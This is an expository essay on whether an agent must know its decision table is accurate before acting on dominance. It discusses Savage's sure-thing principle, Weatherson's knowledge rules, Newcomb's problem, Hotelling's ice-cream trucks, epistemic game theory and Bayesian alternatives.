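# Must an agent know that its outcome table is accurate before it acts on dominance?

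## What is an outcome table, and when does one option dominate another?

In decision theory, an outcome table is a grid that represents a choice. Each row is an option open to the agent, and each column is a state, a way the world might be that helps determine what an option leads to. Each cell gives the outcome of that option in that state. One option dominates another if its outcome is better in every column. An agent who reasons by dominance chooses the better row without needing to work out which column describes the actual world.

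Dominance is among the least disputed principles in decision theory, but applying it to an inaccurate table can lead to a bad choice. If a cell is wrong, or if the table has no column for the actual state of the world, an option can be better in every column and still turn out worse. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must know that its table is accurate before choosing an option because it is better in every column, or whether belief, justified belief, or a high enough probability is sufficient. The question applies to a person choosing how to get to work and to an AI agent that ranks its actions with a learned world model, the part of the system that predicts what those actions will lead to.

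### Options, states and outcomes

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a man who offers to finish making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, unbroken egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three acts and two states (the egg is good or it is rotten) give six consequences, which range from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as the same act.

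Numbers can represent the consequences, with higher numbers for better ones. In *Knowledge* (2024), the philosopher Weatherson gives the example of Ragnar, who can walk to work or take the bus. The table below adds a row to Weatherson's, in which a colleague offers Ragnar a lift.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 5 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 |
| Lift | 4 | 6 |

Ragnar needs probabilities to choose between walking and the bus. If the chance of rain is 0.4, walking has an expected value of 3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5) and the bus 3.6, so he should take the bus even though it will probably stay dry. If the chance of rain is below 0.25, walking has the higher expected value.

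The lift is better than the bus in both the rain and the dry, so it strictly dominates the bus. It also strictly dominates walking. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If the lift were worth only 3 in the rain, the same as the bus, it would still weakly dominate the bus.

Strict dominance guarantees a higher expected value whatever the probabilities of the states. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of state *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the values of options A and B in that state. Then

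EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ).

If A strictly dominates B, every bracket is positive. Probabilities are never negative and sum to one, so at least one is positive, and so is the total. For the lift against the bus, with *p* as the chance of rain, the difference is 1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, which is never less than 1. Weak dominance guarantees only that the difference is never negative. If the lift is worth 3 in the rain, the difference is 2 × (1 − *p*), which is zero when rain is certain.

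The derivation assumes that the listed states cover every possibility, since otherwise their probabilities would not sum to one. It also assumes that the choice of option does not affect the probability of any state, so the same *p*ᵢ multiplies both *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ.

Weatherson distinguishes two uses of a table like this, in terms borrowed from the philosopher Peter Railton. A theorist can use it as a criterion of rightness, to explain why taking the bus is rational for Ragnar, and Ragnar himself can use it as a deliberation procedure. Weatherson thinks that tables suit deliberation especially well when one option dominates another, partly because nobody then has to settle whether the probabilities should reflect objective chances, Ragnar's evidence or his beliefs. But an agent who deliberates with a table relies on that table alone, so the agent's relation to it matters, including whether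 the agent knows that it is accurate.

### Why the states must not depend on the choice

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this argument and locates the error in its neglect of the fact that studying raises the probability of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts numbers on it:

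| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, but the student is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and only 20 per cent confident if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8), and not studying has an expected value of −0.6. The proof above does not apply here because the two rows have different probabilities.

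She can mend the table by choosing columns that her decision does not affect. Assume that studying never turns a pass into a fail. Then her figures fix the probabilities of three new states:

| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The expected values are again 0.1 and −0.6, but neither option dominates now, because studying has the better outcome in the middle column. The philosopher David Lewis built his version of decision theory on states of roughly this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific claim about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does.

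Decision theorists disagree about what independence means. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, published the case that divides them, a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. The choice cannot affect the contents, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either state. But the choice is strong evidence about the contents. For an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the predictor, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates an expected value of 950,000 conditional on taking one box and 51,000 conditional on taking both. Causal decision theorists require only that the states be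 causally independent of the options, so they accept the dominance argument and take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, so they reject the table and take only the opaque box. The dispute is still open, but it concerns unusual cases. When the states are independent of the options in both senses, as the weather is independent of Ragnar's route, both groups agree that the agent should take a strictly dominant option.

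### Savage's businessman

The best-known statement of the idea behind dominance reasoning is Savage's story about a businessman. The man is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election is relevant to how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democratic candidate was going to win. So he decides to buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage calls the general rule the sure-thing principle. Roughly, if a person would prefer one act knowing that an event occurs, and would also prefer it knowing that the event does not occur, then the person should prefer it without knowing either way. Except perhaps for the assumption that preferences form an ordering, Savage knew of no other extralogical principle of decision "that finds such ready acceptance".

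The businessman imagines knowing the state, which here is the result of the election. The principle has no clause about whether he knows what the property would be worth to him under each president, although his answers to both questions depend on it. Those values make up the outcome table, which is taken for granted in the story.

Savage replaced the principle with a postulate about preferences alone. He explains that the principle itself would have introduced undefined terms about knowledge and possibility, which would be mathematically useless without further postulates to govern them. Under his postulate, if two acts have the same consequences unless some event occurs, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. The formal theory that grew out of the businessman's reasoning therefore doesn't refer to knowledge of either the state or the table.

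The informal version also lacks the independence condition. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells Richard Jeffrey's variant, in which the election is for mayor and the businessman believes that buying would improve the Democratic contender's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks this contender would be a disaster for the city. Once the result is in, buying is a good deal whoever has won, but before the vote it may be a terrible one because it makes the disaster more likely. Pearl repairs the principle by requiring that the event B be equally probable whichever act the person performs, or P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), where "do" marks an act the agent performs rather than one somebody merely observes. The principle then holds because the expected values of the two acts average the same cases with the same weights.

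Pearl's contrast between deliberate acts and observed behaviour shows why the weights matter. In observed data, smokers can succeed more often than non-smokers among men, and again among women, while non-smokers succeed more often overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can arise because the proportion of men differs between smokers and non-smokers. Pearl argues that no such reversal can occur if smoking is a deliberate act that does not change anyone's sex.

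### How a table can go wrong

Weatherson counts at least ten ways in which Ragnar's original table could misrepresent his situation. The values or the probabilities could be wrong. The rows could leave out an option, include one that Ragnar does not have, lump together options that he ought to compare separately, or split a single option for no good reason. The columns could have the same four faults.

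Several of these errors do not affect a verdict of strict dominance. Wrong probabilities cannot overturn it, as long as they are the same for every row. Splitting "dry" into "dry and sunny" and "dry and cloudy" only repeats a comparison if the outcomes are the same. An impossible column, such as "dry" when it is already pouring, may hide a dominance relation, but removing it cannot make the dominant option worse in the remaining columns. A row for an unavailable option, such as Ragnar taking a lift when his colleague's car is in the garage, matters only if that option is the dominant one.

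A wrong cell is the simplest of the dangerous faults. If traffic crawls in the rain and the lift is really worth 2 there, the bus is the better option in that column and Ragnar has to weigh probabilities again. Savage handles doubts about cells by dividing the columns further. The man with the omelet might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage then counts four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thinks this works "in the greatest generality", though it helps only with doubts that have occurred to the person drawing up the table.

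A state missing from the table can matter more. In Weatherson's example, Ragnar may need to consider snow or an ice storm. Suppose that in an ice storm the bus is worth −2 and the lift, on an untreated road, is worth −100. The lift is ahead by at most 2 points in the two listed states, but behind by 98 in the ice storm. If the probability of an ice storm exceeds 2 per cent, the bus has the higher expected value however likely rain is. Ragnar could not learn this from the original table, because it omits the ice storm.

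Every usable table leaves out some states, so there has to be a standard for which ones may be omitted. Savage allows that it may be useful to ignore states that the person regards as "virtually impossible". Weatherson holds that a state may be left out if the chooser knows that it does not obtain. These standards differ because a person can regard a state as virtually impossible even when it obtains.

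A subtler problem is that merging states can make one option appear to dominate when it doesn't. Suppose "dry" covers mornings with clear roads, when the lift is worth 10, and mornings with roadworks, when it is worth 2. The bus has its own lane and is worth 4 on both. If the two kinds of morning are equally likely, the lift's average value is correctly listed as 6, and it still has the higher expected value. But the lift is worse than the bus when there are roadworks, so the case for it depends on how likely they are. If they are likely enough, the bus has the higher expected value on a dry morning.

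If a table leaves out an option, the comparisons among the listed options still hold. The lift still beats the bus, but it doesn't follow that Ragnar should take the lift, because he might have done better by working from home. Options that are too coarse can mislead in a similar way. If the row for "walk" assumes no umbrella, it gives the wrong outcomes for walking with one.

Weatherson's list has no separate entry for hidden dependence of the states on the options, but the student's first table shows that this fault can also overturn a verdict. She reaches the wrong conclusion even though her values may all be correct and "will pass" and "won't pass" cover every possibility.

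### Believing the table and knowing it

An agent may believe, rightly or wrongly, that its table has none of these faults. It may also have some credence in that claim, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Its belief may be justified, meaning that good evidence supports it. The claim can still be false even if the agent's belief is justified or its credence is 0.95. Knowledge is more demanding, because an agent can know that its table is accurate only if the table is in fact accurate.

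In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published a short paper with counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and philosophers now call cases of this type Gettier cases. Suppose Ragnar leaves the column for an ice storm out of his table because his weather app, which has always been reliable, shows a mild morning. The app stopped updating the day before and still shows yesterday's weather, but today happens to be mild too. His belief that there is no ice is true and justified, but most philosophers would say that he does not know it, because he is right only by luck. If there had been ice on the road, his screen would have looked the same and he would have left out the same column. A rule that required only justified true belief would let him leave out the column and take the lift as the dominant option. Under the knowledge requirement, an agent may reason from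 dominance only if he knows that his table is accurate, so Ragnar could not use this table to choose the lift.

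## Does an ordinary decision table assume that the agent knows it is right?

The main argument for the knowledge requirement starts from a classroom exercise. A teacher draws a table, and the class works out what the agent in the problem should do. Weatherson (2012), in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, argues that the answer follows only if the class assumes the agent knows the table is accurate. He draws two rules from this about what belongs on a table and what may be left off.

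### Professor Dec's two bets

Weatherson imagines a Professor Dec, who introduces dominance to her undergraduates with two bets and two states:

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | −$200 | $1,000 |
| C2 | −$100 | $1,500 |

Of the two bets, C2 loses less money in S1 and wins more in S2. Professor Dec hopes the class will conclude that C2 is the better bet. Nobody suspects that the choice of bet influences the state, so the independence condition is not in dispute.

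Two students object anyway. Stu has found that people are less reliable about paying when they owe more than $1,000. He accepts that C1 will bring in $1,000 in S2, but he thinks the agent might have trouble collecting the $1,500 from C2. Dom wants to add a third state, in which a vengeful God is about to end the world and will send everyone who chose C1 to heaven and everyone who chose C2 to hell. C2 is worse than C1 in that state, so C2 no longer dominates.

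Stu's mistake is harder to identify than it looks. He thinks the agent might go unpaid, not that she will, so he doesn't think the table is false. A small risk of default barely changes the expected payout. If a bookmaker who defaults pays nothing on C2, then C2 still has the higher expected payout in S2 as long as the chance of default is below one in three. But any such risk defeats the dominance argument, because C1 is $1,000 better whenever the bookmaker defaults.

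Professor Dec therefore needs to explain what entitles her to write "$1,500" in a cell and to leave Dom's state off the table. An expected utility theorist could address both by listing every logically possible state and putting an expected payout in each cell. In 2012, Weatherson thought it plausible that the right choice is the one with the highest expected utility, but he rejected this approach because he did not want an account of what tables mean to rest on a controversial theory. In the preface to a draft of his 2024 book, he writes that expected utility is less central to practical inquiry than he once believed, partly because weak dominance reasoning is part of rational choice and does not fit the expected utility model.

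Another way to deal with Dom would be to end every table with a "none of the above" column, so that no state is ever missing. In the 2024 book, Weatherson objects that this would make tables useless. Someone planning a large Super Bowl party can list 32 states, one for each team that might win. A 33rd column would cover the possibility that none of them does. If the league cancels the game, the party is a disaster. If a new team joins in mid-season and wins, interest in the game will be enormous. The party's value in the 33rd column depends on the relative likelihood of these two possibilities, which the planner has no sensible way to estimate. The extra column would also rule out most dominance arguments, since nobody can say that Ragnar's lift beats the bus in every situation he has failed to think of.

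Weatherson adds that anyone who treats an observation as evidence already sets aside the possibilities in which it is false. A person who refused to exclude any possibility could have no evidence about the world. So Dom can't demand that the table include every possibility, but Professor Dec still has to give him a rule for which ones it may omit.

### Alice at the roulette table

To find the rule, Weatherson turns to a simpler choice. Alice is on holiday with a token in her hand, and somebody describes her options like this:

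| Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Put token on table | Win $1,000 |
| Put token in pocket | Win nothing |

Putting the token on the table looks like the dominant option. But Alice is in a casino, the table in front of her is a roulette table, and the token is a chip worth $1,000. If she puts it down, she is betting that the ball will land on 28, the date of her birthday. If she wins, she gets the chip back and another of the same value. The casino is fair and she knows her chance of winning, which is 1 in 38. A fuller table shows how bad the bet is:

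| | 28 (1/38) | Any other number (37/38) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on 28 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Keep the token | $0 | $0 |

The expected loss is about $947. Alice would need about a one-half chance of winning to justify the bet. She doesn't know it, but the ball will land on 28, so the two-row table gives the correct outcome of each choice. Weatherson calls the table "truthful, though frightfully misleading", and asks what makes it so.

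Weatherson suggests that the table misleads because Alice doesn't know that it depicts her choice accurately. If she knew that putting the token down would win her $1,000, it would be rational to put it down. The table is true, so falsehood can't explain why it misleads. Her lack of belief can't explain it either. Alice is too sensible to form beliefs about where a roulette ball will land, but if she irrationally believed that it would land on 28, she would have a true belief that the table was correct, and the bet would still be irrational.

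The same suggestion explains what went wrong in Professor Dec's class. By writing "$1,500", she meant the class to assume that the agent knows she will receive $1,500 if she takes C2 in S2. Stu assumed that the agent doesn't know this. By stopping at two columns, Professor Dec meant that the agent knows either S1 or S2 obtains, and Dom didn't grant that. Weatherson draws two rules:

- It is legitimate to write something on a decision table if and only if the decision maker knows it to be true.
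- It is legitimate to leave a state off the table if and only if the decision maker knows that it does not obtain.

Each rule has two parts. The "only if" part requires the agent to know anything that is built into the table, and the "if" part makes that knowledge sufficient for building it in.

Alice's case shows that an agent can believe a true table without the dominant row being a rational choice, but it doesn't show that knowledge is the missing condition. A chance of 1 in 38 gives her no justification for believing that the ball will land on 28, so she lacks a justified belief in the two-row table as well as knowledge of it. A rule that required only justified true belief, or only high probability, would also forbid her to use the table.

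### Weaker and stronger conditions than knowledge

Weatherson admits that it is hard to find clear counterexamples to the suggestion that ordinary tables presuppose only a justified true belief. His argument for knowledge here rests on David Lewis's notion of naturalness. Roughly, a property is more natural the more the things that have it really resemble one another. Being made of copper is more natural than being either made of copper or owned by a dentist. Weatherson holds that when two interpretations fit what people say and do equally well, we should prefer the one that attributes the more natural thought to them, especially if they hold it tacitly. Professor Dec never says what relation her agent has to the table. If knowledge is more natural than justified true belief, we should interpret Dec as presupposing that the agent knows the table is right.

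Ragnar's stale weather app shows why knowledge would be more natural than justified true belief. What justified his belief had nothing to do with what made it true. Weatherson thinks that a combination of two fairly natural properties is usually fairly natural too, except when something has the two properties in virtue of separate parts. Having a German engine and Italian tyres, for example, does not mark out a real kind of car. He takes Gettier cases to show that justified true belief is a combination of this sort. He also points out that languages usually have a simple way to express knowledge, which suggests that people find the category useful. In a 2003 paper he had argued that identifying knowledge with justified true belief would make knowledge more natural, but he retracts this in a footnote.

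In the 2024 book he relies on a related thought, that what a person can properly take for granted in making decisions is a very important fact about their state of mind. He says knowledge is the most common term of praise for such states, so he would be surprised if the norm for leaving things off a table were considerably more complicated than knowledge.

These considerations are evidence about what people have in mind when they draw tables, but weaker evidence about good decisions, because an unnatural condition might still be good enough. They also do not count against a rule that requires justified belief but not truth, since such a rule does not combine two unrelated features as justified true belief does.

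Knowledge could also be too weak a condition. Weatherson allows that in a game, each player may need to know not only the table but also that the other player knows it, and sometimes that the other knows that they know it. Theorists often assume for convenience that this series never ends, although only the first few steps matter in any particular game. An agent deciding alone has nobody else's knowledge to consider, so Weatherson thinks that knowing the table is enough.

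He argues against any stronger requirement on the grounds that people could not meet it. There is very little that anyone knows, knows that they know, and so on without end, and perhaps even less that anyone is certain of. If a table required either that kind of knowledge or certainty, people would almost never face the decisions that decision theory describes, yet the theory is meant to be useful in practice.

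Weatherson prefers to say that a decision table leaves out some possibilities, and that a good table leaves out only those in which something the agent knows is false. He rejects the view that decision theory, like much of science, applies directly only to idealised cases, in which everything on the table can have a probability of exactly 1. He thinks this misuses the word "idealised". When Ragnar's table omits the ice storm, it doesn't describe a more perfect Ragnar. If the table gave "no ice storm" a probability of 1, it would represent him as irrationally certain of something that is only very likely. Weatherson has no conclusive argument for his own view. He considers its most plausible rival to be the view that one may leave out a possibility if its probability is too small to affect the decision.

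He also finds some evidence in how he told Alice's story. He said that she knew the casino was fair and knew her chance of winning. Readers included both facts in her decision table without asking whether she was certain of them, or knew that she knew them.

### Two ice-cream trucks

In the 2024 book, Weatherson defends a more cautious principle, which he calls Knowledge Allows Exclusion. If a chooser knows that a possibility does not obtain, they may use a table that excludes it. This is a special case of a principle he credits to the philosopher Jessica Brown, that knowing something is enough to make it permissible to rely on it. He stays neutral on the converse, that a chooser may exclude a possibility only if they know it does not obtain. This converse is the knowledge requirement, which the 2012 rules assert.

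Weatherson's main argument uses a textbook version of a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Two ice-cream trucks must choose at the same time where to park on a beach with five evenly spaced locations. Two customers sit at each location. Ice creams all cost the same, and each customer buys one from the nearest truck. If the trucks are equally near, one of the two customers goes to each. The trucks always sell ten ice creams between them, so it is enough to list the sales of the first truck:

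| First truck parks at | Other at 1 | Other at 2 | Other at 3 | Other at 4 | Other at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A truck sells more ice creams at location 2 than at location 1 in every column, three more in two of them and one more in the rest. Location 2 therefore strictly dominates location 1, and by symmetry location 4 strictly dominates location 5. Location 3 does not yet dominate location 2, because if the other truck parked at location 1, a truck would sell eight at location 2 but seven at location 3.

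But the other driver faces the same table, so locations 1 and 5 are strictly dominated for her as well. Deleting her two end columns and the first driver's two end rows leaves nine cells. In those cells, a truck at location 3 sells 6, 5 or 6, depending on whether the other truck is at 2, 3 or 4, while a truck at location 2 or 4 sells 5, 4 or 5. A second round of deletion therefore removes locations 2 and 4, and both trucks park in the middle of the beach. With 2*k* + 1 locations, it takes *k* rounds to reach the middle.

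Game theorists usually justify these deletions by assuming common knowledge. Everyone knows the table and knows that nobody will choose a strictly dominated option, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without limit. This assumption allows as many rounds of deletion as the beach example needs. Weatherson wants to assume less, partly because such common knowledge leads to paradoxes and partly because it seems to prove too much, since real businesses are less alike than unlimited deletion implies.

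He assumes only mutual knowledge, which means that each driver knows the table and knows that neither driver will choose a dominated option. Whatever people know is true, so neither driver will park at either end. Each driver knows this about the other, strikes out the end columns, and finds that location 3 dominates what is left. On a beach with five locations, mutual knowledge is enough to put both trucks in the middle. On a beach with seven, it rules out only the two locations nearest each end, so the trucks could finish anywhere from the third location to the fifth. Ruling out more locations would require further layers of knowledge.

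Striking out a column excludes a state from the table. The first driver strikes out "other at 1" because she knows the other truck won't park there. Weatherson argues that this step would be a fallacy if knowledge did not permit exclusion. But game theorists and sensible players accept it, and the number of rounds they accept matches the number of layers of knowledge. He stresses that the drivers themselves can reason this way, not just an outside theorist working out where they will park. He sees nothing special about the ice cream case, so he concludes that knowledge permits exclusion in general.

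The game is an unusually easy test, however. Location 3 outsells location 2 by one ice cream in four columns and sells one fewer in the other. So location 3 has the higher expected sales unless the driver thinks it more likely than not that the other truck will park at location 1. The same is true of location 3 against location 4, with the other truck at location 5. A driver who is only moderately confident that her rival will avoid the ends should park in the middle anyway, and if she is wrong she loses a single sale. Striking out the end columns does no harm in a game like this, which may be why nobody objects to it. An omitted column in which the dominant option is a catastrophe, like the ice storm on Ragnar's untreated road, would test the principle more severely. Weatherson himself thinks that what a person knows can change with the choice the person faces, so he would not assume that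 Ragnar still knows there is no ice storm once so much depends on it.

### Players who believe but do not know

The match between rounds of deletion and layers of knowledge seems less impressive given a standard theorem in epistemic game theory, which studies what players must believe to play in a certain way. The theorem says that if all the players are rational and have a common belief that all of them are rational, they will choose only options that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Pacuit and Roy, in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, call this probably the most fundamental result in their field. Common belief has the same layered structure as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows". Any particular game needs only a finite number of layers, as in Weatherson's count of rounds, but they are layers of belief rather than knowledge.

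Bonanno (2015), in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, proves a version of the theorem in which players can be wrong. A player in his models believes whatever is true in every state she considers possible, and the actual state need not be one of them. He also finds that ruling out such mistakes and requiring common knowledge would not narrow down the players' choices, because common knowledge of rationality and common belief in rationality are compatible with exactly the same choices. If the two truck drivers have a common belief that both are rational, they will meet in the middle of the beach, just as they would with common knowledge.

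The theorem is less informative about mistaken payoffs. Game theorists traditionally assume that the game is common knowledge, and Bonanno's models use the same payoffs in every state, so his players can be wrong about each other but not about the payoffs. Still, a shared belief in the table is enough for both drivers to make the deletions, even if the table is false and leads them to a bad choice. Suppose they both believe that the customers are evenly spread, when in fact all ten are at location 1. Both drivers delete the end locations, then locations 2 and 4, and they park at location 3 and sell five ice creams each. On the correct payoffs, location 1, which they deleted in the first round, is at least as good as any other location wherever the other truck goes.

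Some statements of the theorem do require the common belief in rationality to be true. Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, state that it follows from "true common belief (or common knowledge) of rationality". If the belief is true, the players are rational, and without this a theorist could not predict their choices. Bonanno ensures the same thing by assuming that players are never wrong about their own choices. A player then believes her own choice is rational only when it is, so a common belief in everyone's rationality cannot be false.

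A player, unlike a theorist, uses the belief to choose her own action. Suppose the first driver believes her rival will avoid the ends of the beach, but the rival is careless and parks at location 1. The first driver parks at location 3 and sells seven ice creams, one fewer than she would have sold at location 2. A theorist who relied on her belief to predict the rival's choice would have been wrong. This can't happen in Weatherson's version, because he infers from the drivers' knowledge that neither will park at the ends. The driver doesn't use that inference in her own reasoning. She starts from the belief that her rival won't park at the ends and works out where to go, and she would have reasoned the same way if the belief had been true. Its truth affects how many ice creams she sells, but defenders of knowledge and defenders of justified belief disagree about whether it also affects how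 well she reasoned, and the theorem does not settle that disagreement.

With weak dominance, truth makes a difference even to the formal result. Bonanno considers a stronger standard of rationality, which forbids a player to choose an option that is weakly dominated across the states the player considers possible. He applies it to the following game, in which each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

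| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

For the row player, *a* weakly dominates *b*. Suppose he is certain that the column player will choose *c*. Both options would then give him 1, and he chooses *b*. The column player correctly expects *b*, which leaves her indifferent too, and she chooses *d*. The row player gets nothing, although *a* would have given him 1 whatever she chose. Both players meet the stronger standard, and they have common belief that they do. If they had common knowledge instead, this outcome would be impossible, because the row player could not have ruled out *d* when his opponent was going to choose it.

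This is better evidence for a truth condition than anything in the ice-cream game. The row player sees no reason to reject *b* because he has ruled out a column that actually obtains. But the example favours knowledge only over false belief. Bonanno calls belief "knowledge" when no player is mistaken in any state. His models don't represent justification or being right by luck, so they can't distinguish knowledge from justified true belief.

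Belief in this literature is also much stronger than ordinary belief. Pacuit and Roy explain that a player who believes something gives it a probability of 1. The theorem therefore replaces knowledge with a certainty that might be mistaken. It does not show that ordinary belief, which leaves some room for doubt, is enough for deletion. Weatherson rejects certainty as a standard for exclusion, arguing in the 2024 book that if someone can be subjectively certain of something without knowing it, then it is implausible that such certainty is enough.

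A game theorist could reply that a state with probability 0 adds nothing to a player's expected utility, so it makes no difference to her whether the table includes its column. But suppose Alice becomes certain, for no good reason, that the ball will land on 28. On this reply, she can delete the columns for all the other numbers, and the bet is her best option given her beliefs. Bonanno counts a choice as rational if it is optimal given the player's beliefs, so by his definition she is rational to bet. Weatherson says she is irrational to bet, and most people would agree. They can explain why by saying that her certainty is unjustified, without also saying that she lacks knowledge.

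### From the textbook to a real choice

Most of this evidence comes from invented tables. When Professor Dec writes that C2 pays $1,500 in S2, it does, because she stipulates the payouts. The class can't discover that the agent went unpaid, or that the agent was right about the payout only by luck. C2 is the right answer whether the agent knows the table is accurate, is certain of it, or has a justified true belief in it. Since the answer to a classroom exercise is the same under all three descriptions, Weatherson has to appeal to naturalness to choose between them.

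He makes a related remark in the 2024 book, that it would be very odd for a textbook to represent a decision problem with a table that has no column for the actual world. This may be odd only because the author of a textbook decides which world is the actual one, so she would be misdescribing her own example if she left it out. But Ragnar can omit the actual state of the weather without noticing, however careful he is.

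Even if authors presuppose that the agent in an example knows her table is accurate, it doesn't follow that a real agent needs such knowledge. An exercise in mechanics may tell students to ignore friction, and they must then assume that there is none. An engineer who ignores friction in a real machine knows there is some, but judges it too slight to affect the result she needs. The students' assumption is part of the problem they were set, whereas the engineer's justification depends on how large the error is. Similarly, a real agent could be entitled to use a table on weaker grounds than knowledge, such as a well-founded belief that any errors in it wouldn't change the ranking of the options.

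Weatherson answers part of this. He refuses to require certainty because he insists that decision theory is for real choices. If the agents in the exercises know their tables, then a real agent who knows her table is in the same position and may reason as they do. This is a fair argument that knowledge is enough. But the knowledge requirement also depends on the claim that an agent who falls short of knowledge may not reason this way, and the exercises never show such an agent making a choice. Weatherson describes his 2012 case as an argument largely by elimination and says that it is not meant to be conclusive.

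Stu's question is a good one outside the classroom. If a bookmaker he had never met offered him C1 and C2, he would want to know whether this bookmaker paid out on large wins, and the fact that Professor Dec's agent never had to ask wouldn't help him. According to Weatherson's first rule, Stu may write "$1,500" in the cell only once he knows he would get the money. Until then, he has to split S2 into two columns, one in which the bookmaker pays and one in which the bookmaker defaults. C2 is no longer dominant on that table, so Stu has to decide how likely a default is.

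## Can probabilities replace knowledge of the table?

When Stu splits S2 into two columns and asks how likely a default is, he begins to reason as an orthodox Bayesian would have from the start. Bayesians represent an agent's uncertainty with credences that obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents expected utility theory as the orthodox account of rational choice. On this theory, an uncertain agent should prefer the option with the highest expected value, as measured by her own desires. A Bayesian can argue that the knowledge requirement is then unnecessary, because an agent can draw up a table that she cannot be wrong about.

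### A table with nothing left out

The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes the standard practice since Savage as using states that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Exactly one of them must obtain, so the table cannot omit the actual state. A cell cannot be false either, because for Savage an act is an assignment of consequences to states. If Professor Dec's agent takes C2 and S2 obtains but the bookmaker doesn't pay, her only mistake was to treat two states as one.

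An agent who would rather not divide S2 can put an expected payout in the cell. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the bookmaker would default on C2 and pay nothing, she writes $1,425 instead of $1,500. This figure is an average of the possible payouts weighted by her credences, not a prediction of what she will receive, so it isn't wrong if she receives nothing. C2 is still better in both columns, and Stu has no remaining objection.

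Dom can have his extra state as well. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from Weatherson. Assume that the agent values every dollar equally and thinks that, if one of the listed states obtains, S1 and S2 are equally likely. C2 is better by $100 in S1 and by $500 in S2, so it gains $300 on average over C1. Now add an unlisted state in which C2 does $9,700 worse than C1, and write *q* for the probability that one of the listed states obtains. The expected advantage of C2 is

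300*q* − 9,700(1 − *q*) = 10,000*q* − 9,700.

This is positive only if *q* is above 0.97. More generally, suppose that an option is ahead by *m* on average when one of the listed states obtains, and behind by *L* when none of them does. It has the higher expected value if and only if

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *m*).

The 2 per cent limit on Ragnar's ice storm is an instance of this formula, with *m* at most 2 and *L* equal to 98.

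The formula also shows why no single probability is high enough for every decision. If choosing C2 cost the agent only $300 in the unlisted state, a probability just above one half would be enough. If it cost the equivalent of a billion dollars, the agent would need a probability above 0.9999997. If hell is infinitely bad, Dom's state would settle the choice however unlikely it was. A Bayesian can answer Dom by insisting that utilities are finite and pointing out that a God who punishes people for choosing C1 seems no less likely than Dom's, so the two possibilities cancel out.

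This reply is powerful because it explains the classroom exercise, where everyone treats *q* as 1 and any positive margin is enough, and also covers agents who lack knowledge. If an agent's credence in the listed states is 0.99, under the knowledge requirement she cannot argue from dominance, but she should still take C2 when the possible loss is $9,700. On this view, dominance is a shortcut for cases in which the full calculation would give the same answer, and using it does not require knowledge.

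### The column for everything else

The agent needs a value for *L* to use the formula, and Weatherson's Super Bowl example is meant to show that she may not have one. The planner's 33rd column covers both a cancelled league and a popular new team, and she can't say which is more likely. Weatherson says the error bars on these probabilities are bigger than the probabilities.

A Bayesian could reply that values can be measured by asking people to compare options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The party planner could compare lotteries too, and if pressed, she would eventually give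 a number for the 33rd column. But Weatherson objects that she has no sensible way to arrive at that number, and the method of lotteries only records her answer.

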